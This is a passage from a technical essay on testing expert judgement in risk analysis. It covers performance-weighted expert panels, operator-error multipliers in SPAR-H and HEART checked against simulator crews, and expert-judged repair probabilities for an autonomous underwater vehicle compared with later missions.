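and the analyst averages it over the questions. If the whole interval runs from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. Doubling the score therefore corresponds roughly to halving the range. But the score doesn't measure width alone. In an example from Hanea and Nane, percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the expert has put nearly half of the probability between 15 and 17.

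The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

weight ∝ C × information if C ≥ α, and zero otherwise.

Suppose one expert has a statistical accuracy of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, while a more confident colleague has scores of 0.002 and 1.1. With no cut-off, the confident expert gets about 0.5% of the weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's in the same study. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three.

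Small differences in statistical accuracy mean much less, but they still affect the experts' weights. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same ranges for ten questions. One of them also gets four medians exactly right but scores 0.39 for statistical accuracy, compared with the other's 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as below it. If their information scores were equal, the more precise expert would get less than half the other's weight.

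The cut-off ensures that, in the long run, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the value of α. Cooke (2022) writes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that analysts can choose the value that gives the combined distribution its best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. He stresses that the others still contribute, since their answers help to set the overall interval and the analyst records their reasons. A client who has paid for ten experts may still be surprised that so few are given any weight.

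Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a range that none of the experts thinks likely. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6.

### How the joint panels scored

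The joint study gave every expert equal weight, for what Goossens and Cooke call "programmatic reasons". They also calculated how well performance weights, which are based on the two scores, would have done on the calibration questions.

| Panel | Experts | Calibration questions | Statistical accuracy, performance weights | Statistical accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
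| Dry deposition on surfaces | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Deposition by rain | 8 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Uptake by farm animals | 9 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Uptake by soil and plants | 6 | 31 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Radiation doses inside the body | 9 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 10 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because more questions make the test stricter. In all seven rows, performance weights did at least as well as equal weights and were more informative. The two deposition results are a problem for the study, because it adopted equal-weight ranges that conflicted with the results of its own calibration questions.

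The soil and plant panel scored poorly even with weighting. When Goossens and Cooke recalculated its scores as if it had answered only ten questions, they were still just 0.04 and 0.01. Performance weights can favour the better experts on a panel, but they can't help much if nobody on the panel is well calibrated.

Some panels were not scored against known answers. The panel on radioactive material on the ground had 505 questions, more than any other panel, but no calibration questions. For the panel on late health effects, the answers to the calibration questions depended on future data about survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan.

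### The record across studies

Delft's database of studies that used the classical model lets researchers compare many panels. It began with 45 studies, and Colson and Cooke added 33 carried out between 2006 and March 2015. They left out two large programmes, on the Montserrat volcano and on food-borne disease, because the same experts sat on many of the panels.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies passed the test of statistical accuracy. In a later set of 530 experts, about three-quarters scored below 0.05, compared with the one in 20 or so expected if all were well calibrated. Experts can pass this test even when their ranges miss the true value four times out of ten, so the high failure rate is strong evidence against putting a single expert's range into a risk model unchecked.

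Combinations did much better than individual experts. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of statistical accuracy and information in all but one of the 33 studies, typically scoring 3.4 times as high. In 12 of the studies, the best-scoring combination was the best expert alone. Cooke's 2022 update covers 58 studies up to 2021, with 615 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 53 of those studies.

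These comparisons are in-sample. The analyst scored the weights on the same questions that had determined them, which biases the results in favor of performance weights. The true values of the quantities needed for the model almost never become known, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation instead of scoring the weights on those quantities. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's calibration questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits.

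Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4 and varied widely. They scored more than seven times as high as equal weights in one study and less than half as high in another, where they had scored higher in-sample. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49 studies, with a typical advantage of 1.6.

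The shrinkage comes from lower statistical accuracy. On questions that hadn't set the weights, performance weights averaged 0.43 in the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights still won because their ranges were much more informative. Cooke and his co-authors consider the gain in informativeness worth the loss of accuracy, and 0.43 isn't a bad score, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But most splits had only two or three test questions, so the test can detect only gross errors. In a safety case, a range that is too narrow may lead a regulator to approve a dangerous design, while one that is too wide may only lead to more study. An analyst who worries mainly about ranges that are too narrow could reasonably prefer equal weights.

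### The dispute over leaving questions out

Earlier cross-validation had given weaker results. Robert Clemen, who raised the issue in 2008, left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the omitted question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but no significant difference when they extended it to 40.

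Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32%, which the analyst then tests on the missing tail. The reverse happens when a head is left out, so over ten tosses the combination looks almost 90 times worse than it did on the full data.

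The bias in this example is real, but it is largest when the tosses split evenly. With seven heads and three tails, leaving out one toss at a time lowers the score by less than a tenth. Colson and Cooke give another reason for caution about the earlier results: Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those in the original database, and Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard software.

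### Are some experts really better?

Critics also worried that the scores might reflect luck. An expert may be tired that day, or the analyst may happen to pick questions that suit one person. Under what Cooke and colleagues call the random-expert hypothesis, such noise explains all the differences in the experts' scores, so it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer.

To test this, they had a computer randomly shuffle the panel's answers to each calibration question, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. The computer did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies, then compared the scores of the shuffled panels with those of the real one.

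If noise alone explained the results, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. It was above the shuffled median in 42, and in a test that also accounts for the size of the differences, the probability of such a result arising by chance is less than one in 100 billion. The researchers estimate that noise could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

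This is stronger evidence than cross-validation that experts differ in skill, because it uses all the calibration questions at once and doesn't depend on how the experts' answers are combined. It can't show that the better experts are also better on questions whose answers aren't known.

### How good are the calibration questions?

Ten questions is a small test. On average, only 0.5 true values would fall in each of a well-calibrated expert's two outer intervals, whereas a common rule of thumb for such tests is an expected count of five. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences. He defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden the experts, and argues that it is usually enough because experts within a panel differ so much. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the workshop lasts a day or more and the experts have no more than 35 other questions.

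It isn't clear that longer tests favour performance weights. Only three of the 58 studies in Cooke's update had 20 or more calibration questions, and equal weights scored better in two of them, even in-sample. But three studies are too few to settle the question, and the shuffling test suggests the opposite, since real panels differed more clearly from shuffled ones when there were more questions.

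A more serious doubt is whether the calibration questions resemble the questions of interest. Goossens and Cooke argue that a field with real experts must have relevant measurements, even if nobody can measure the quantity of interest itself. This argument holds up well for the plume, because much the same physics governs it at 1 km and at 50 km, but less well for their study of water pollution from Dutch chemical plants. The experts in that study compared the failure rates of activities such as storing chemicals in tanks and unloading ships. The analysts had no data on these activities, or on anything in the same field, so they based the calibration questions on incident records and equipment failure rates from handbooks. As the same paper mentions, some data handbooks also draw on expert judgement, so a few of the "known" answers may not have been measurements.

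Skill doesn't always carry over from one task to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging individual quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between them. They advise analysts to ask calibration questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, preferably about results that will appear soon after the elicitation. They also say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

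Even a perfect set of calibration questions validates the expert without validating the coefficient that the expert estimates. A panel with an excellent record on plumes at 1 km could still share a false belief about how plumes behave at 50 km.

### What a study costs

Goossens and Cooke estimate that past studies took between one person-month and one person-year of work in total. The studies used between 4 and 20 experts, who each spent between a few hours and a week on the assessments. Travel, training and the amount of documentation account for much of the variation. This is far less work than the years of laboratory research that went into the containment questions, but that research produced evidence about the reactor as well as the experts.

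Performance weights take extra work because someone has to find the calibration questions. Analysts may have to search for measurements not yet published, and they usually need help from specialists in the field, who then can't serve on the panel. Cooke and colleagues reply that the most effort usually goes into writing clear questions, which any good study needs, and that clear questions make it easier to find suitable calibration questions. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain the method to clients.

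Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried performance weights on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that the weights can improve a group's estimates, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They left decision-makers to judge whether the weights are worth the extra time. Equal weighting needs no calibration questions and works with any kind of estimate. Credentials such as age and experience can't replace calibration questions, because they rarely identify the person who will do best.

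An analyst who needs only a best estimate can get much of the benefit without calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one, using 570 calibration questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors that were typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging the whole distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

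For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. An analyst who skips the calibration questions can still get this kind of improvement, but cannot tell whether the panel's ranges are too narrow.

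## Operator-error multipliers, tested in control-room simulators

A risk model of a nuclear plant may include dozens of operator errors, too many for an expert panel to judge one by one, so analysts usually rely on human reliability analysis, a family of methods with ready-made numbers. The analyst looks up a nominal error probability, the error rate for that type of task under ordinary conditions, and applies a multiplier for each condition that changes it, such as stress or badly written procedures. Each method's developers chose its multipliers by judgement, and every later analysis reuses them.

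Idaho National Laboratory released the first version of SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) for the NRC in 1995 and the current one in 2005. Jerry Williams proposed HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) in Britain in 1985, and it is also used in rail, healthcare and offshore engineering.

### A worked diagnosis

SPAR-H divides operators' work into diagnosis, such as deciding which pipe has burst, and action, such as turning a switch. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes.

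Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault under high stress (×2). The problem is highly complex (×5) and the procedures are poor (×5), while the other five factors are normal (×1). With these multipliers, which are the ones in the NRC's 2005 manual, the error probability is

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 0.5.

If the crew had no procedures at all, that multiplier would be 50 and the result would be 5, which is impossible for a probability. The manual therefore prescribes a correction when three or more factors are unfavourable. If N is the nominal probability and C is the product of the multipliers, the corrected probability is

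N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1).

For the example, this gives 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34. The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds instead of the probability. The nominal odds of an error are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by fifty gives 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 0.34. The result stays below 1 however large the multipliers are.

Because the correction starts only at the third unfavourable factor, adding a difficulty can lower the calculated error probability. A crew with no procedures (×50) and high stress (×2) has an error probability of 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the task is also moderately complex (×2), the correction applies and the probability drops to 0.67. Multiplying the odds in every case would avoid this, giving 0.50 without the added complexity and 0.67 with it.

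### Where SPAR-H's multipliers came from

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of the numbers to THERP, a handbook of human error rates that the NRC published in 1983. The nominal 0.01 is THERP's probability that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The 0.001 for actions matches several THERP entries and goes back to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which gave that figure for operating a switch by mistake.

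The developers based the complexity multipliers on the number of alarms that sound at once. THERP puts the chance of a wrong response at 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. The developers treated three alarms as normal, which gave multipliers of 2 and 5. They then applied the same multipliers to diagnosis, although these THERP figures were for actions. A diagnosis can also be hard because a single gauge is misleading, which a count of alarms barely reflects.

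| Condition during a diagnosis | Multiplier, 1995 | Multiplier, 2005 | Basis of the 2005 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress | 2 to 5, shared with complexity | 2 | THERP's multiplier for skilled staff |
| High complexity | 2 to 5, shared with stress | 5 | THERP's figures for three and six alarms |
| Poor procedures | 5 | 5 | Nearest THERP figures imply 3 |
| No procedures | 10 | 50 | THERP's figures for procedure errors |
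| Poor teamwork, later "work processes" | 10 | 2 | HEART and the developers' judgement |

The multiplier for missing procedures depends heavily on which THERP entry the developers chose. One table implies a multiplier of 50, while another, which covers checking tasks, gives a multiplier of only 2 for working without written material.

The 1995 version had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload, whose multiplier was at most 5 unless the crew ran out of time. The 1999 revision split it into separate factors for time, stress and complexity, and stress and complexity could each reach 5. The combined multiplier for extreme stress during a highly complex task therefore rose from 5 to 25. Boring and Blackman map both new multipliers of 5 to the same level of the old factor, which looks like double counting. Under the 1995 rules, the diagnosis in the worked example would have come to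 at most 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25.

For some factors, the developers had no error rates. They likened poor teamwork to poor training and gave it the same multiplier of 10. They also used judgement to set most of the multipliers below 1, which lower the estimated error probability when conditions are good.

A match with THERP does not show that a multiplier is correct, because many of THERP's figures were themselves its authors' estimates. Boring and Blackman accept that their mapping does not guarantee valid error probabilities.

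### HEART and 25,000 papers

HEART has nine types of task and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity has the highest, at 17, and shortage of time has 11. The analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, and calculates

(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1.

Suppose the nominal probability is 0.003, and the analyst thinks that 30% of the unfamiliarity effect and 50% of the time effect apply. The adjusted multipliers are then 5.8 and 6, and the error probability is 0.003 × 5.8 × 6 ≈ 0.10. A colleague who used the same published multipliers but judged the proportions to be 10% and 20% would get 0.023, less than a quarter as much.

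Sources disagree about what the proportion means. Williams describes it as how much of the condition is present. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review for the NRC, describes it as the chance that the condition is present at all. The arithmetic is the same, but an analyst who is certain that a crew will be slightly short of time would enter perhaps 10% under Williams's definition and 100% under the review's.

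Williams later checked the multipliers against published experiments. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, report assessing about 25,000 papers and abstracts. They accepted only studies that counted errors, had at least ten participants per condition and used people representative of the working population. Only 180 papers qualified. They looked at how the results for each condition clustered, estimated the worst case and used judgement to handle outliers.

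They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, revised six and added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Some of the 32 had new supporting evidence, while others simply had no new evidence against them. For example, the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives kept its multiplier even though nobody had systematically studied it.

All six revisions raised multipliers for conditions with small effects. The multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures went from 1.2 to 3. The one for unnecessary team members went from 1.03 to 1.2, largely because of a study in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was present. That candidate was also being tested and wasn't helping to drive, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of an extra operator in a control room.

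HEART's multiplier for emotional stress rose from 1.3 to 2, while SPAR-H allows up to 5 for extreme stress. The multipliers in the studies that Bell and Williams cite range from 1.02 to 2.2, but stress in a laboratory is presumably milder than stress in a reactor accident.

Bell and Williams's review is much more thorough than the usual defence of an expert's number, though Williams was checking his own method and his company paid part of the cost. They are confident that the conditions matter and about their relative importance. But they say the size of each effect is still an open question, and a risk model depends on those sizes.

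### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real operators in the control-room simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes the study's purpose as evaluating the methods themselves. Thirteen analysis teams predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform.

The crews faced two kinds of accident. In a steam generator tube rupture, a thin tube breaks and radioactive water leaks out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crew must find out which steam generator is damaged, isolate it and bring the pressure down. In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators stop receiving water, so the crew must restore the supply or find another way to cool the reactor. The NRC lists nine operator actions for the tube rupture and four for the loss of feedwater.

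Without knowing the results, the analysis teams predicted each action's probability of failure and named the conditions that would most affect the crews. Halden's staff ran the scenarios, counted how many crews failed to meet the success criterion and assessed how difficult each action had been. A separate group of experts then compared the predictions with the results. This check was more independent than the one the NUREG-1150 panels had, but it relied on the assessments of difficulty, which were partly a matter of judgement, as well as on the crews' failures.

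*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later summary, reports that predictions that were too low in one accident scenario were too high in another. A single correction to all the multipliers therefore couldn't fix the errors. The summary puts the spread between calculated and experimental results at close to "three digits", which presumably means a factor of nearly 1,000.

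The summary also reports that the quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, and attributes this to a lack of clear guidance in the methods. This makes it hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from the multipliers or from the person applying them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up that used crews and a simulator at an American plant. Several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate the analyst's effect from the method's.

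Two careful analysts can get very different probabilities from SPAR-H. In the worked diagnosis, one might call the task moderately complex instead of highly complex, which lowers the probability from 0.34 to 0.17. Another might keep the high complexity but call the stress extreme and the procedures incomplete, which raises it to 0.83. Time has an even larger effect. In the THERP figures behind SPAR-H, the chance of a failed diagnosis falls from 0.1 at 20 minutes to 0.01 at 30 minutes, so disagreeing about which of those times the crew must act by changes the nominal probability tenfold.

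Bell and Williams cite the Halden work among studies that found HEART's assessments to "broadly correlate with known data". Such a correlation helps in deciding which tasks to improve first. But it would be just as strong if every HEART probability were ten times too low, and a risk model that used them would then understate the danger from operator error.

### How much 14 crews can prove

If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the zero-failure bound gives a rough upper limit of 3/14, or 21%, on the failure probability. With so few trials, it's better to use the exact formula:

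1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19.

If all 14 crews succeed, the true error probability could still be as high as 19%, which is 190 times SPAR-H's nominal value for an action, 0.001. All 14 would succeed 98.6% of the time if the true probability were 0.001, and 49% of the time if it were 0.05. A perfect result therefore favours 0.001 over 0.05 by only about two to one, although the second value is 50 times the first.

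The simulator is much better at separating hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose seven of the 14 crews fail at another action. The exact 95% lower limit on its failure probability is 26%, above the 19% upper limit for the action at which every crew succeeded. The researchers could be confident that the second action is harder, and could also reject a predicted failure probability of 0.01 for it.

It would take about 3,000 failure-free runs to support an error probability of 0.001 for a single action. With one run per crew, that would require more than 200 groups of 14 crews. At two hours per run and eight hours a day, the runs would occupy a simulator for 750 days, or about three working years. Every crew would also have to be away from its plant, and crews that repeated the scenario would learn from it, so their later runs wouldn't be independent trials.

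More runs wouldn't remove the difference between a simulator and a plant. Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas a real accident may begin during a quiet night shift. A low failure rate in the simulator could partly reflect that readiness.

The crews' failure rate also can't confirm the individual multipliers, because it tests only the final probability, which depends on all of them together. If a third of the crews fail in the worked diagnosis, the result fits 2 × 5 × 5, but it fits 5 × 5 × 2 or a single multiplier of 50 equally well. The result could also fit because one multiplier is too high and another is too low.

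### Whether the factors multiply

Suppose each multiplier is correct on its own. The combined result can still be wrong, because two difficulties together may be more or less harmful than the product of their separate effects. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds the effects of many of its factors instead of multiplying them. Its rule for combining multipliers W₁, W₂ and so on is

1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …

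With the three multipliers from the SPAR-H diagnosis, this rule gives 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so the probability is 0.1. Multiplying gave 0.5, or 0.34 after the correction. IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method, would handle complexity separately, so its answer would differ, but the comparison shows that the choice of rule can matter as much as the value of any single multiplier.

Baweja and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory interviewed eight developers and researchers about how their methods combine factors. Most said multiplication was a historical convention, and some liked it because it gives higher, more cautious estimates. None offered a strong mathematical justification. Several cared more about identifying what makes a task difficult than about the final number, and regarded a calculated probability above 1 as a sign that the task needed fixing.

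The experiments the team reviewed generally found that the effects of different factors add. Studies of heat and noise, for example, seldom found that the two together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. But most of the research covered only one or two factors at a time, and some of it measured general job performance instead of errors, so it is weak evidence about a crew that faces stress, a complex fault and poor procedures at once.

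The developers also disagreed about whether there was evidence that factors together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The interviewee for HEART said there was none, yet HEART multiplies the factors. Two conditions that each make errors five times as likely therefore produce a factor of 25, whereas adding the increases would give 9. The interviewee for NARA, a version of HEART adapted for nuclear plants, said that in certain cases the data had shown a larger effect than adding would give.

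Factors that don't influence one another can still have effects that multiply. If poor lighting doubles the error rate whatever the noise level, and noise doubles it whatever the lighting, the two together quadruple it. This is a counterexample to Baweja and colleagues' rule that adding is appropriate when factors don't influence one another and multiplying may be when they do. Whether effects add also depends on the scale. The review counts another method, SLIM, as additive because it sums the experts' weighted ratings. But SLIM treats the sum as a logarithm of the error probability, so the effects multiply when the sum is converted back to a probability.

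Adding modifiers can also produce impossible probabilities. Baweja and colleagues tested IDHEAS-ECA's formula on 3,671 combinations for each of five kinds of mental failure, using the three most severe modifiers for each kind. The calculated probability exceeded 1 in 2% of the cases for team coordination and 86% for understanding a situation, and the highest value was 48. These cases were deliberately extreme, but accident analysts have to deal with extreme conditions. Baweja and colleagues recommended an S-shaped conversion that keeps the tasks ranked in the same order and every probability below 1.

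The effect of good conditions is even harder to quantify. SPAR-H halves the probability of a diagnosis error for highly experienced crews. NARA's developers tried for a couple of years to give credit for favourable conditions, but gave up because they found no consistent effect. Their interviewee called it "the John Wayne effect", meaning that an outstanding operator may rescue the situation but might not be on shift.

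### What it takes to measure one multiplier

To test the stress multiplier directly, researchers would give comparable crews the same task with and without stress. If stress doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 2,300 under each condition for a rise from 1% to 2%, and more than 23,000 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the range that matters for SPAR-H's actions.

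No research programme could pay for that many runs with licensed crews, but operators already spend a lot of time in simulators for training. Two databases hold records from these simulators. The NRC developed SACADA with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant, where instructors record how crews perform in training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects similar records from simulators in South Korea for its HuREX database. Since the plants pay for the training anyway, the main extra cost is recording and classifying what the crews did.

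Training scenarios don't vary one condition at a time. Stressful scenarios also tend to be complex, and researchers have reported a strong positive correlation between stress and complexity. A statistical model can split the increase in errors between the two, but if few scenarios are stressful and simple, the split will depend heavily on the model's assumptions. This makes SPAR-H's separate multipliers for stress and complexity hard to test.

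Simplified simulators give researchers more control. Students can learn to use one quickly, so researchers can run hundreds of trials and assign the conditions at random. Students also make more errors than licensed operators, which makes a difference easier to detect. But time pressure that raises students' error rate from 10% to 20% might not raise a licensed crew's from 0.1% to 0.2%. Training might protect the crew almost completely, or the crew might depend on routines that they no longer have time to follow. Researchers still need some experiments with licensed operators to find out whether the multiplier applies to them.

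To support IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC has compiled simulator results, operating records, laboratory experiments and expert judgements of error probabilities. Using this compilation to check a multiplier is partly circular unless the expert judgements are removed first.

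## Fault-repair probabilities for an underwater vehicle, compared with its missions

To find out whether a repair to a robot submarine will hold, engineers have to send the vehicle out again and see if the fault comes back. They can test the probability of an operator's error in a control-room simulator because it uses real operators, but they have no such test for repairs.

In *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, Brito and Dawson (2020) followed fault repairs on the Explorer, an autonomous underwater vehicle made by International Submarine Engineering. The Explorer travels a programmed route with no link to a ship. If it fails under Arctic ice, its owners may lose both the vehicle and the evidence of what went wrong.

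### What the experts judged

Test dives had revealed 54 faults. In January 2010, five experts met in Halifax, Canada, and first judged how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle. They were the vehicle's most experienced developers and users, so some may have had a stake in the answers. They used a procedure called SHELF, in which experts agree on upper and lower limits, each state their own median and quartiles, compare the results and settle on one distribution for the group.

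They then judged how likely the planned repair was to eliminate the fault, on a scale from 0 (no confidence in the repair) to 1 (certainty). The group agreed on a single figure without a range, so nobody can score these answers for overconfidence the way the Delft studies do.

The risk model uses the figure as follows:

P(loss from the fault after repair) = P(loss from the fault) × (1 − repair probability).

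If a fault has a 2% chance of causing a loss and the repair probability is 0.9, the chance drops to 0.2%. If the true repair probability is 0.5, the chance is 1%, five times as high. Over six missions under the ice, including repairs at the judged probabilities lowered the calculated risk of losing the vehicle by 11% to 24%. Brito and Dawson say that a reduction of this size can decide whether a mission goes ahead.

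### Why the check needed real missions

A simulation of the vehicle would have needed the repair probabilities as inputs, so it could not have checked them. With a repair probability of 0.9, the fault would have remained in about 10% of 10,000 runs, which would only have reproduced the number the engineers had put in. Real missions can provide a check because whether a fault recurs does not depend on the panel's estimate.

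After the workshop, two identical vehicles made 20 missions. Six were Arctic surveys in April 2010, lasting 223 hours and covering about 1,200 km. The other 14 were trials near Vancouver and Halifax, lasting 62 hours in total. In July 2011 the panel met again, with one member replaced, and answered eight questions about each repair. These covered whether the engineers had understood the fault, whether they had carried out the planned repair or a different one, whether they had tested it, whether it had proved robust, how much effort it had taken, and whether the effort and cost were as expected.

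The check took little extra work because the missions would have taken place anyway. The extra work was mainly a three-day workshop for five experts and the recording of faults. But the results came too late to help with the decision to send the vehicle under the ice in 2010.

### Five faults came back

Brito and Dawson give results for 45 faults, of which five recurred:

| Fault | Judged repair probability | Repair carried out? | Effort | Missions on which it recurred |
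|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 42 | 0.5 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 44 | 0.5 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 46 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 54 | 0.1 | Yes | 4 | 2 |

Of the 45 faults, the panel had given 15 a repair probability of 0.5 or lower, and all five faults that recurred were among those 15. If the judgements had been unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of this would have been about one in 400. However, faults 42, 44 and 46 recurred on the same three missions, so they may be symptoms of one problem. Counting them as one fault raises the chance to about one in 43, which is still reasonable evidence that the panel could tell good repairs from doubtful ones.

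Three of the five faults came back after receiving neither the planned repair nor any other. These cases show that the risk model was wrong to assume that planned repairs get done, but not whether the repairs would have worked. Only the repairs to faults 46 and 54 visibly failed.

The absolute values are harder to assess. If a fault's chance of recurring is 1 minus its repair probability, the panel's figures imply 12.6 recurring faults, but only five recurred. Brito and Dawson write that the experts tended to underestimate the risks, whereas these totals suggest that they overestimated them. The totals don't prove this, because a fault can remain after a failed repair without reappearing in 20 missions.

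### Which features predicted recurrence

Brito and Dawson used a generalised linear model, a form of regression that can handle yes-or-no outcomes. They treated each mission as a trial in which a fault either recurred or stayed away. If p is the probability that it stays away, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α₀ + α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ + … + b.

The Xs are features such as the judged repair probability, the αs are the weights the computer estimates, and b allows for random differences between faults.

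They started with eight features: the judged probability and the answers to seven of the follow-up questions. After dropping those that didn't appear to matter, they were left with two:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 6.67 × repair probability + 0.865 × effort + b.

The 90% ranges are 3.2 to 13.1 for the first weight and 0.24 to 2.1 for the second. For a fault with a repair probability of 0.5 and an effort of 1, the right-hand side is 4.2 if b is zero, which means a 1.5% chance of recurrence on each mission. Raising the effort to 4 lowers that chance to about 0.1%. Brito and Dawson conclude that analysts should consider how much work a repair takes as well as the experts' probability. They suggest that tight schedules lead to quick fixes that leave the root cause in place.

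Of the ten faults with a repair probability of exactly 0.5, the three that came back had efforts of 1, 1 and 2, while the other seven had efforts of 4 to 40. But two of the three that came back were never repaired, which may explain their low effort. The engineers may also have worked harder on the repairs that the panel doubted, in which case the forecast helped to change the outcome. The unit of effort isn't clear either. The paper gives it as person-months, but two repairs have an effort of 80, which would be almost seven years of work for one person.

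The regression is fragile because it started with more features than there were recurring faults. In the full model, the weight on the repair probability was −267, so the model predicted that faults the panel thought easier to fix were more likely to recur. After Brito and Dawson removed four features, the weight became +11.2. The final model also has no constant term α₀, so if b is zero, it predicts that a fault with a repair probability and effort of zero has a 50% chance of recurring on each mission. Fault 1 is such a fault, and it recurred on one of 20 missions.

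The panel also answered the follow-up questions after the missions, when it could have known which faults had returned. To use effort in a forecast, analysts would have to estimate it before the missions, and nobody has tested whether such an estimate would predict recurrence equally well.

### How much a few missions can show

If a fault does not recur in any of the 20 missions, the exact zero-failure upper bound on its chance of recurring is 14% per mission. For the six Arctic missions alone, the bound is 39%. The records can therefore reveal a pattern across 45 faults but can't confirm the repair probability of any one of them.

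The missions provide even less evidence about the probability of losing the vehicle. *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments* (Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) reports a maximum error of 9% between the predicted and actual risk for the Arctic campaign, but a handful of missions can't measure the risk of loss that precisely. The comparison also relied on a second workshop to assess the new data, so it wasn't independent of expert judgement.

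Brito and Chang (2018) studied another vehicle, the Nereid-UI, in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*. Five experts judged 113 ways it could fail under ice, and the analysts sorted the answers to each question into an optimistic and a pessimistic group. For a five-hour mission, the optimists' figures gave an 18% chance of loss and the pessimists' gave 45%. The optimists' model therefore predicted about 13 successes in 16 missions, and the pessimists' about 9. The crew launched and recovered the vehicle successfully on 15 of the 16.

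Brito and Chang nevertheless conclude that the pessimists were more reliable. Their test used 6 as the observed number of successes instead of 15. They got 6 by calculating that a vehicle with a success rate of 15/16 has a 38% chance of exactly 15 successes, then multiplying that chance by 16. With the real count, the conclusion reverses, because the chance of at least 15 successes is 19% under the optimists' model and about 0.1% under the pessimists'.

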